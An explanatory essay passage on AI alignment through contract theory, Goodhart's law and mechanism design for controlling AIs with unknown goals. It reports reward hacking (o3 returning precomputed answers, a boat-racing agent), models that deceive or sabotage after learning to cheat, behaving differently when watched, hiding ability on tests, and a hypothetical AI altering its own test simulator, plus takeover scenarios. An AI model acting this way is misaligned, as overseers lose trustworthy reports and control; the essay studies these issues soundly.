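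The best contract may ignore things the owner could easily measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 for workers who have several tasks, only some of them measurable. One of their examples was a teacher. Suppose she works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and, as her school asks, spends 20 on material for standardised tests and 20 on creative problem-solving. If her pupils gain √(t × c), where t and c are the hours she spends on each, they gain 20. The school can't measure creativity, so it adds a bonus for test scores alone. She now works 50 hours, all of them on test material, and her pupils gain √(50 × 0), which is zero.

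The formula is extreme because it makes both kinds of teaching essential. Holmström and Milgrom found that in a case like this the best contract pays no bonus, however accurate the tests are. In milder cases, a small bonus is best.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to self-driving cars. Designers can reward a car for arriving quickly, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard. So they may do better to weaken the reward for speed, or even leave it out. A car doesn't have to divide limited working hours between the two aims, but they still conflict because it can't both take a gap in the traffic and leave it for another driver.

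### From contracts to rewards

Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in AI.

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The designers didn't foresee a side effect |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court can't check what matters | No known training method can reward what matters |
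| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |

OpenAI encountered the first of these problems when it trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The AI learned to circle a group of targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Some of the economists' remedies carry over too. When a contract doesn't cover a decision, someone still has to make it. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that the firm should belong to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint profit. In some cases, the owner should sell the firm to the manager, who then bears the full cost of any neglect. For an AI, the equivalent is a reward based on the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI that labels photographs for a social network might also earn rewards for the network's growth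 and lose them for bad publicity. Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas, and a reward for accurate labels alone might treat that like any other error. The wider reward would still count harm to other people only if it also hurt the company.

Theories about bargaining apply less well to AI. A worker may hide what she knows to get better terms, but designers don't negotiate with an AI over its reward. However, a sufficiently capable AI might try to stop them from changing it.

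### What fills the gaps?

Contracts work despite their gaps because law, custom and conscience supply the terms they leave out. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier safety research, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase. She might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so she acts as if her contract had a term about vases.

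A rule against breaking anything would be a poor substitute. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, most people would want the worker to ignore the vase, unless perhaps the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main claim is that an AI must learn to predict what a community would condemn in each situation and count that condemnation against an action. This differs from learning one person's preferences because a norm belongs to a group.

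Language models have become much better at predicting how people will judge an action, since they learn from text in which people constantly judge each other, but they don't always act on those predictions. In June 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported that o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. The model did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring program, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but instead it found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. When METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating of this kind matched the user's intentions, it said no every time. These results concern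 one model from 2025, but they show that an AI can recognise an unwritten term and still break it.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, the Bank of England hoped to control the growth of the money supply through interest rates, because the amount of money people held had followed incomes and interest rates fairly predictably. That relationship broke down after new banking rules took effect in 1971. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, concluded in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers use it to control something. A later, better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

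*Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay for alignment researchers, explains Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, it made tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

Goodhart's pattern broke down when banks and their customers changed their behavior. A proxy can also fail when nobody reacts to it, as David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant explained in 2018. Suppose a company hires whoever scores highest on a test. The winner was probably lucky as well as skilled. Very high scores may reflect something other than skill, such as an obsession with tests. If the company coaches its staff for the test, their scores may rise without their work improving. Applicants may also cheat, which is the only one of these failures that requires someone to work against the company.

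Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. As the selection became stricter, the large model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. The gain followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers had moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance.

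### What happens to whatever the score leaves out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this kind of decline is certain. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the AI's score covers only some of them. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level.

They first proved that if the AI settles on an outcome, every attribute missing from its score will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the AI could raise its score by slightly reducing one of those attributes and using the freed resources to increase something the score includes.

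One of their examples is a social network that gives equal weight to advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, variety and wellbeing start at 6, and none can fall below 0. The total is 18. If the AI's score counts only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20 at first, when all four reach 5, so early results would make the score look like a good one. But the AI keeps raising revenue and engagement until each is about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which brings the total down to about 14.

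The losses can be much larger. Suppose a household has £10 a day to spend, £x on food and £y on heating, and its welfare is ln x + ln y. The best split is £5 each, which gives 2 ln 5, or about 3.2. An AI scored only on food might leave a tenth of a penny for heating. Welfare is then ln 9.999 + ln 0.001, or about −4.6, the same as if the household had only 10p for each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where pushing any attribute far enough in any direction leads to an outcome that is either impossible or worse than any level we choose. In those cases, whatever the score includes, welfare will end up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem doesn't depend on how the AI searches for a high score.

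In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the floor may not be low enough. If the household has to spend at least £1 on heating, the AI's choice gives a welfare of 2.2, which is worse than an even split of the full £10 but better than the 1.4 from spending £2 on each and leaving the rest in the bank. Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although a poor score can do harm in those cases too.

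Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current situation. Then an AI that fully maximises the score will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. The condition seems plausible for an attribute like heating. Neither version of the argument shows how quickly the harm would arrive.

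### Would a fuller score help?

Adding heating to the score isn't enough if the weights are wrong. An AI that maximised ln x + 0.001 ln y would spend about a penny on heating, and welfare would be −2.3. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Suppose resources are limited and an outcome can't be improved on one attribute without losing some of another. Then some score that rewards every attribute is highest at that outcome, even if people would hate it. In one example, a restaurant's AI has a score that rewards both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that such scores exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

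*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a step towards a goal can cause similar trouble. Suppose an AI earns 100 for reaching a goal but can reach it only once every 100 days, an average of 1 a day. If the designers also give it 5 for each day it is ready to reach the goal, it earns the most by staying ready and never reaching it.

Designers can usually correct a flaw once they have seen it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept this and note that most reward hacking in earlier research was harmless. But they worry that a very capable AI has too many possible strategies for anyone to rule out the bad ones in advance. They imagine an AI that runs a power grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters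 the simulator that tests its software.

Marklund and colleagues also estimate that a safe objective must contain at least K/p bits of information about what people want, where K grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome. When p is tiny, the designers need instructions for a vast number of situations, much as they would if they were writing a complete contract. The researchers think the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes. But their theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals either nothing about other outcomes or only something about a fixed group of similar ones. An AI that generalised better from what it knew of people might need far less information.

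They also proved that limited optimisation can do better than none, even with little information about what people want, which matches the shape of Gao's curve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy resembles renegotiating a contract. If the household spends £8 on food and £2 on heating, another pound adds roughly 1/8 to welfare if spent on food and 1/2 if spent on heating. Someone could score the AI on heating alone until spending reached £5 on each, then change the score. This works only if the AI wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its score.

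### Who are the parties to the contract?

Even a complete contract between a factory owner and her manager could require him to empty acid into the river, because the laundry downstream had no say in it. Korinek and Balwit consider what goal an AI would need in order to serve everyone it affects. Economists would use a social welfare function, which scores each outcome for society as a whole. One version adds up everyone's utilities. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose an AI can give two people utilities of either 10 and 2 or 5 and 5. The sum is higher for 10 and 2, but Rawls's version favours 5 and 5.

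Both versions put 4 and 1 last, as would the two people themselves. Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory way to settle every disagreement, so Korinek and Balwit set a weaker standard. They call an AI socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings on which society broadly agrees. Where people disagree, society may leave the choice to the AI's operator or settle it through politics. Korinek and Balwit warn that an operator who tried to act for everyone would become a dictator wherever they misjudged what people wanted.

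*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that alignment is always relative to somebody, so we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. One of its examples is software that predicts crime from arrest records. The records mostly show where police have been, so the software sends more officers to the same districts, where they make more arrests. The residents of those districts have the least power to correct this pattern. According to the paper, such conflicts are likely to grow as AI systems take on more kinds of work and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was easier to align because it had a narrow task and few people had a direct stake in it.

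### Where the comparison breaks down

A worker who breaks a vase can lose her wages, job and reputation, but an AI has no wages or property to lose, so a court would have to pursue the company behind it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that such outside penalties are hard to transfer to machines. They think machines could have a closer equivalent of guilt and shame, because designers could train an AI to count expected disapproval as a loss.

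A worker already has her own aims when she signs a contract, but training largely creates an AI's aims, so the reward serves as both its upbringing and its contract. Korinek and Balwit think this is partly a difference of degree, since parents and military leaders also try to shape what people want, and programmers often have to work around software they can't fully change.

The difference matters when the reward is flawed. A teacher can collect a badly designed bonus and still care about her pupils, and if the school drops the bonus, she can go back to teaching them properly. A flawed reward may also change what an AI does in other situations. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research, though nobody had rewarded it for either. When they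 told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly didn't appear. The rewards were the same in both cases, so their effect also depended on what the model had been told about cheating.

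## Can incentives make an AI with unknown goals do what people want?

If training can give an AI goals that nobody intended, its users are in much the same position as an owner who has hired a manager without knowing what he cares about. Economists have long studied how owners can still get good work from such managers. Since 2019, alignment researchers and economists have argued about whether that research is a reason to think an AI catastrophe is less likely.

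### How much would a misaligned AI take?

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that starts with AIs becoming very good at whatever people can measure quickly, rather than with one machine suddenly seizing power. In his scenario, an AI can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to these AIs, so profits rise and complaints to the police fall, whether or not anyone is better served or safer. For a while people correct the measures and do get richer, but eventually the systems become too complicated for them to steer.

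In the second part, some AIs seek influence. Training might not remove them, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, leaves people unable to recover, and then they stop cooperating.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this didn't fit what economists know about principals and agents. Economists measure an agent's advantage by its agency rent, the amount it earns above its next-best alternative because the principal can't see everything it knows or does.

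*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a numerical example that we can set in the paperclip factory. If the manager ignores the machines, the factory earns nothing that day. Routine maintenance costs him £1 worth of effort, and the factory is equally likely to earn £1 or £7. Thorough maintenance costs him £2 worth of effort, and the factory has a five in six chance of earning £7 and a one in six chance of earning £1. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him £2 for thorough maintenance and keep £4 of the expected £6.

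But she sees only the takings. Her best contract pays him £3 on a £7 day and nothing on other days. Thorough maintenance then brings him £2.50 on average, or 50p after his effort. Routine maintenance would also leave him 50p, so he would skimp if she paid any less. The 50p is his agency rent, and she keeps £3.50 on average.

The manager gets this rent because the owner can't charge him for a bad day. If he had savings, she could sell him the day's takings in advance for £4. He would then do the thorough job for his own benefit and earn no rent. An AI with no money of its own couldn't make that deal either.

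Hanson expected rents to grow roughly in line with the work. If every figure in the example doubled, the rent would be £1 and the owner would keep £7. He read Christiano's scenario as requiring rents and losses to grow so fast that people ended up worse off than before, and he knew of nothing in the research to support that. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence isn't among them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents already, and the rents in those models are typically modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with a more capable candidate.

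In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya at ten and reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Economists mostly study agents that courts or rivals can punish, so Armstrong thought their findings would be largely irrelevant to an agent that could get away with betrayal.

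One reader objected that a list of deposed child rulers is a biased sample, and that we need to know whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. If they don't, the gap in ability between adviser and ruler may not be what makes an adviser dangerous. Another reader noted that if every model assumes perfect rationality, none can show what happens as agents get smarter.

### What the agency models leave out

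In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the agency literature for its implications about AI and consulted several economists. They also asked Christiano, who said that his scenario didn't need unusually high rents, because AIs could earn ordinary rents, build up influence and use it later, perhaps violently. Agency models measure what a worker gains by shirking, but not the harm he could later do to his employer using his pay.

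Small rents can add up to a large share of savings. Suppose AIs receive 5p of every pound of income and save all of it, while people receive 95p and save 3p of it. The AIs then own five-eighths of all new savings. This could happen only if AIs could keep their earnings, which at present would go to their owners. Carlier and Davidson noted that an AI that is switched off after each task would also struggle to keep anything from one task to the next. They expected rents to rise if AIs' work became harder to monitor, and to fall if companies could easily copy an AI and make the copies compete. The size of the rents is still an open question, which they thought new agency models could help answer.

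The paperclip maximiser does imply an enormous rent, since it takes everything its owner has. But nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and Bostrom's programmers don't. In an example from Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could add such an action to a model, but would have to assume, rather than learn from the model, whether a real AI would find one and whether its owner would foresee it.

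Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that results often depended heavily on a model's details, and that most models assume someone will enforce the contract. They thought the enforcement assumption might be reasonable, because people would stop using AIs that broke agreements. One reader doubted that people would notice broken agreements in time. Another argued that an AI's "contract" is really the motivation its designers give it, which no court has to enforce. But that only helps if designers can specify the motivation correctly, and rewards have gaps just as contracts do.

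Hanson replied that critics can object to any theory's assumptions, and that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. He had claimed only that the burden of argument fell on those who thought AI was radically different. His case is a good reason not to assume that rents will grow enormously, but a much weaker reason to think that an AI able to defy its owner would settle for a rent.

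### Do language models respond to incentives?

AI agents already carry out tasks for people on the internet, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) proposes using the economics and law of agency to deal with the risks. Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran an early test of whether language models behave like the agents in the economic theory, reported in *Of Models and Tin Men*. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play a shop assistant who must serve the customer's interests but also represents a company. In one version the company was Shell, and the instructions described the assistant as a climate sceptic devoted to Shell's profits. A customer with $50,000 wanted an electric car if possible, and the shop offered a $40,000 Tesla or a $50,000 petrol Porsche. Phelps and Ranson varied whether the model expected the customer, Shell, both or neither to see its explanation.

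GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche about two-thirds of the time when Shell would see the explanation, but chose the Tesla in 90 of 92 recorded answers when Shell wouldn't. GPT-4 chose the Porsche in 233 of 240, no matter who would read the explanation. In another version, the assistant followed OpenAI's ethical guidelines, and the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models picked the comedy every time.

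GPT-3.5 acted a little like an employee who behaves differently when the boss is watching. But Phelps and Ranson had told both models at some length to serve Shell, so the experiment mainly shows which instructions the models followed. Neither model could earn anything, and Phelps and Ranson left the effect of incentives to later studies. In *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, Phelps suggests that training models to be safer may make them more likely to ignore a particular user's commands, but two models from 2023 are weak evidence for that.

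The experiments also didn't separate two problems that economists treat differently, adverse selection and moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines both for AIs that delegate work to other AIs. Adverse selection arises when, before taking the job, an agent knows something about itself that the principal can't observe. Moral hazard arises when the principal can't observe what the agent does after taking the job.

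*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a newer study of moral hazard by Saig and colleagues. A user pays for an answer but can't see which of three language models wrote it, so the service could save money by using a weak one. The researchers used data on the length and quality of each model's answers to calculate payments that would make the best model the most profitable choice. The user pays 3 cents for a long answer without checking it. If the answer is short, the user has another model write one for comparison, and pays 47 cents if the original compares well. The user does 14 per cent better under this contract than under the best simpler one the researchers compared.

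This scheme works if the company selling the service wants money, which is a safe assumption. It is much less clear whether the AI itself responds to payment. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect AIs to pick up their providers' interest in profit through training, but admit that their argument partly conflates AIs' interests with their providers'. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, described earlier, models wrote no better when winning would fund an outcome they had ranked highly.

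### Rules for an AI that nobody fully understands

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what a designer can do when she doesn't know an AI's goals or capabilities. Mechanism design is the study of rules under which self-interested parties choose to be honest and do what the designer wants. An auctioneer can raise money without knowing how the bidders' brains work, and Bergemann and colleagues want to manage AIs in a similar way.

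In their model, each AI has a type, which consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs and how well it can observe the situation. Only the AI knows its type. The designer announces the rules, and the AI reports something about itself. The rules then determine its instructions and reward schedule. Finally, the AI observes the situation and acts. A report can be a test score, an interview or a record of past behaviour. An infinitely negative reward represents a ban.

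An AI can hide an ability but can't fake one, just as a strong chess player can lose on purpose but a beginner can't beat grandmasters. In the model, one AI can pass for another only if it can do everything the other can and is at least as well informed. A high score on a hard test therefore proves that the AI has at least that much ability, but a low score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

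With this restriction, Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design. If the designer can achieve an outcome with any set of rules, she can also achieve it with rules under which the AI does best by reporting its type truthfully and following its instructions.

To see why, suppose each type of AI has found its best strategy under some elaborate set of rules. Those rules can be replaced with new ones under which the AI reports its type and is told to do what that type would have done. If an AI could gain by lying under the new rules, it could have gained under the old ones by copying the other type's strategy, so its own strategy wasn't the best. Copying is possible because a more capable AI could always have sent any message that a weaker one could.

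This means that the designer can consider only rules that make honesty and obedience the AI's best choice, since no other rules would do better. It doesn't mean that real AIs will be honest. The rules also have to deter an AI from combining the two kinds of misconduct, by understating its ability and then disobeying.

Even unlimited rewards can't produce every behaviour. Suppose an owner wants 100 boxes of paperclips on busy days and 50 on quiet days, but only the AI can tell which days are busy. On a busy day the AI values making 100 boxes at 5 and making 50 at 3. On a quiet day it values making 100 at 4 and making 50 at 1. To get 50 boxes on quiet days, the owner must make the reward for 50 at least 3 higher than the reward for 100. But any difference above 2 makes the AI produce 50 on busy days too.

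Bergemann and colleagues give a general test for such cases. The test goes through a loop of situations. In each one, it takes the AI's value for the action the designer wants there and subtracts the AI's value for the action she wants in the next situation. Rewards can support the plan only if no loop has a negative total. Here the total is (5 − 3) + (1 − 4) = −1, so rewards cannot support it. A similar test checks that no type gains by passing for another. If the owner could tell busy days from quiet ones herself, she could set a separate reward for each and the problem would disappear.

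### One limit or several?

Their example of hidden ability uses simple formulas, which we can illustrate with an AI that orders wire for a factory. Each day the factory needs θ tonnes, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and only the AI sees θ. If the AI orders a tonnes, the owner loses (a − θ)². The AI would rather order θ + b, where b is its bias, and the owner can only set a limit on orders. A lower limit reduces overbuying but leaves the factory short on busy days. If she knew b, and the AI could place orders of any size, her best limit would be 1 − b. With a bias of 0.2, a limit of 0.8 cuts her average loss from 0.04 with no limit to about 0.029.

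Some AIs can't arrange large orders. Bergemann and colleagues assume the owner knows how bias varies with ability, but not how able her AI is. She can test it before setting the limit. The table applies their method to pairs of models she considers equally likely.

| | Largest order it can arrange | Bias | Best limit if she knew the model | Best limit she can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abler model is less biased** | | | | |
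| Weaker model | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Abler model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Abler model is more biased** | | | | |
| Weaker model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Abler model | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

When the abler model is less biased, the owner does as well as if she knew which model she had. The abler model has no reason to fail the test, because failing would bring a tighter limit. The weaker model would benefit from the looser limit but can't pass the test.

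When the abler model is more biased, the owner would like to give it the tighter limit. But then it would fail the test on purpose to get a limit of 0.8 instead of 0.6. A higher score therefore can't bring a tighter limit, so the best she can do is set the same limit for both models, and she gains nothing from testing. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a case where models of middling ability are more biased than either weak or very able ones. The middling models then share one limit, while a model that proves it is very able can get a looser one.

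In another example, every AI can place any order and the owner is unsure only about its bias. A single limit is again best, as long as no possible bias is too large. The limit equals 1 − √(m² + s²), where m is the average bias she expects and s² is the variance of the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the limit is 0.71.

Bergemann and colleagues use the variance of the AI's bias to study the value of interpretability, or research that helps people understand what an AI wants. They find that reducing the average bias makes reducing uncertainty more valuable, and vice versa, because a better-aligned AI gets more freedom and the owner gains more from knowing how it will use that freedom. When the average bias is high, though, the owner can lose more if the bias is certain. The owner loses about 0.075 if the bias is certainly 0.4, but 0.073 if it is equally likely to be 0.3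 or 0.5, because the limit restrains the more biased AI while leaving the less biased one fairly useful.

Bergemann and colleagues also use one AI to help control another. If the owner knew the first AI's bias, b, she could cancel its effect by charging the AI 2b per tonne, because −(a − θ − b)² − 2ba is highest when a = θ. Suppose a second AI can observe b but might misreport it because it is biased too. Bergemann and colleagues add rewards for extreme orders that would tempt the first AI only if the second had lied. The second AI dislikes those orders so much that it tells the truth. The proof needs only a known limit on the second AI's bias. In a real factory, the owner would have to offer rewards for disastrous orders and rely on both AIs to calculate well enough that the first never places one.

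### Actions the owner has never heard of

The designer in this model doesn't know which actions her AI can take, but she has a complete list of the actions it might have. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows only some of the agent's options. He proved that the contract that guarantees the principal the highest payoff is linear, so the agent gets a fixed share of the proceeds.

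Suppose the owner knows that her agent has a method that earns £9 on average and costs him £1 of effort. He may also have methods she doesn't know about. She offers him a third of the takings, so the known method would leave him with £2 after effort. He will use another method only if his third is at least £2 on average, which means average takings of at least £6. Her two-thirds are then worth at least £4 on average, and no other contract guarantees her more.

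This reasoning assumes that the takings can't fall below zero. Suppose an AI finds a gamble with an even chance of earning £30 or losing £1,000. It has no money to cover its share of a loss, so the gamble is worth £5 to it, compared with £2 from the known method. The owner would lose £490 on average. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that Carroll's result excludes actions such as sabotage that could severely harm the principal. It proposes research on the best mechanism when designers have to weigh that risk against an AI's usefulness. The wire example also excludes severe harm, because the worst the AI can do within its limit is order the wrong amount of wire.

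### Do the assumptions hold for real AIs?

Bergemann and colleagues claim only that AIs' choices are consistent enough to describe as preferences, not that AIs literally want things. They cite Mazeika and colleagues in support, but later tests, described above, found much less consistency. Bergemann and colleagues also accept that an AI's preferences may depend on its prompt. If so, even a well-designed test might reveal the AI's bias under the test's prompt but not under a customer's.

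Training complicates this further because, as UK AISI notes, developers can change an AI's utility function in response to what it does, which is unusual in economics. An AI that knew this might behave well during training to keep its goals. Bergemann and colleagues add that selection could have a similar effect without any planning by the AI, if developers retrain the AIs they catch misbehaving and keep the rest.

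Their model assumes the AI wants rewards in addition to the other things it prefers, but a trained AI may not want the rewards used to train it. Promising it a reward works only if it wants that reward. Limits are more dependable. An AI that isn't permitted to order more than 0.71 tonnes can't do so, whatever it wants, as long as the software enforces the limit. The results about limits are therefore a better guide to managing current AIs than the results about finely tuned rewards.

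Still, the owner has to know whether more capable models are more or less biased, and she can't learn this from a test of ability. If she wrongly believes they are less biased and gives the more capable model in the table's last row a limit of 0.9, her average loss from that model is about 0.10, compared with 0.08 under the common limit. The encouraging result therefore depends on knowing whether AIs come to share human aims more closely as they become more capable, which is one of the main questions in alignment.

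The designer must also keep her word. This is easy when abler models are less biased, because each model gets the limit she would have chosen anyway. But suppose abler models are more biased, and she promises every model 0.71 tonnes regardless of its score. If an abler model then shows its full ability, she will want to cut its limit to 0.6. A model that expected this would hide its ability, and she would learn nothing from its score. Bergemann and colleagues treat AI companies' published safety policies as commitments of this kind, but a company can revise its policy. They leave for later work rules that change in response to an AI's past actions.

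Armstrong's objection to Hanson also applies here. Limits and rewards restrain an AI only while someone else has the power to enforce them, so an AI with more power than its overseers wouldn't have to accept their terms.

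## Is a paperclip maximiser like a corporation or a market gone wrong?

An AI powerful enough to refuse anyone else's terms reminds many people of a large company. Two science fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, made the comparison within two weeks of each other in December 2017, and both meant it as more than a metaphor.

### Companies as machines with one goal

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's version of the paperclip story, in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because they already knew companies that behaved this way. A start-up hopes to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the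 payments from their earnings.

Chiang was puzzled that an AI could solve problems no human could, yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. He called the ability to ask this "insight" and decided that corporations lack it too. In his view, their managers may have it, but capitalism rewards them for letting the market decide what is good. He concluded that the fear of superintelligence is sincere but mistaken, and that people should worry instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Common Dreams (2017) had written two weeks earlier that corporations and runaway AIs both lack any intrinsic interest in human welfare.

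In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. The law treats them as persons, and they have goals and a life cycle. Stross argued that a company's implicit goal is revenue, whatever it makes, because a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. He called Musk's car company, Tesla, a battery maximiser. Companies usually pursue revenue by selling things, but they sometimes change their surroundings so that money reaches them anyway.

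Stuart Russell also draws the comparison, but he treats it as a reason to take AI more seriously. In a Financial Times column republished by the NZ Herald, he describes the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit: "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine." In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) expects people to give powerful AIs purposes like profit or engagement, rather than anything as odd as paperclips. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists a corporation's profit among the quantities that economists maximise, much as AI researchers maximise reward.

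O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* applies the idea to financial markets. In the flash crash of 2010, trading software malfunctioned and share prices collapsed for a few minutes. The article presents the software as a bigger problem when it works properly, because it then maximises short-term shareholder value and ignores everything else.

### Does the likeness make the AI less real?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted much of the comparison but rejected Chiang's conclusion. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) describes companies and future AIs as two kinds of non-human optimiser. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligent AI could likewise understand human values and ignore them.

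However, a shared mechanism doesn't show that one of the two things is imaginary. A fusion power station would resemble a star in many ways, but that is no evidence that engineers can't build one. If anything, the existence of one kind of single-minded optimiser makes a second kind more plausible.

Alexander also objected to explaining a belief by the character of the people who hold it. Some Hollywood celebrities who campaign about global warming have behaved badly, but their behaviour isn't evidence about the climate. The history doesn't fit Chiang's account either, since the fear of superintelligence began with people like Bostrom at Oxford and reached Silicon Valley's billionaires later.

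One reader replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That is a fair reading of most of the essay. But the same reader pointed out that the essay then gives no reason to think AI is safe unless capitalism is safe too, and Chiang believes it isn't. His one direct argument is that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could equally describe a mathematician who only proves theorems. The earlier example of a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis shows that such a mathematician could still be dangerous.

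### How clever is a company?

The comparison can also make people complacent, because if companies are misaligned superintelligences and humanity has survived them, it may survive AI too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, have both replied that companies have roughly human-level intelligence and consist of people.

Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because it can divide up the work. Many problems don't divide so well. A company that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 would have hired the best player it could find, and would have played about as well as that player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

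A company can also ask everyone for ideas and choose the best. Suppose the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of 100 ideas then averages about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165, so the extra 900 people add only about 15 points. Even this assumes that the managers can recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a committee of experts would probably have voted against. A commentator took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win.

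Companies are also slow, which gives governments time to react, and their staff have interests of their own. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because she would be the one to go to prison. Tobacco companies did great harm for money, but their directors, employees and shareholders would all have opposed a plan that killed everyone, including them.

These replies apply to companies run by people, so they lose force as companies replace people with software. Stross observed in 2017 that a company keeps an employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than a program. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* describes a future with "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves". An early example was the DAO, an investment fund without managers whose members voted on how to allocate its money. A fully automated company would be very like Bostrom's AI, but only because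 it would have become an AI itself. It could think much faster than its regulators and copy its best decision-maker, and it would have no executive who feared prison.

### The same factory under different goals

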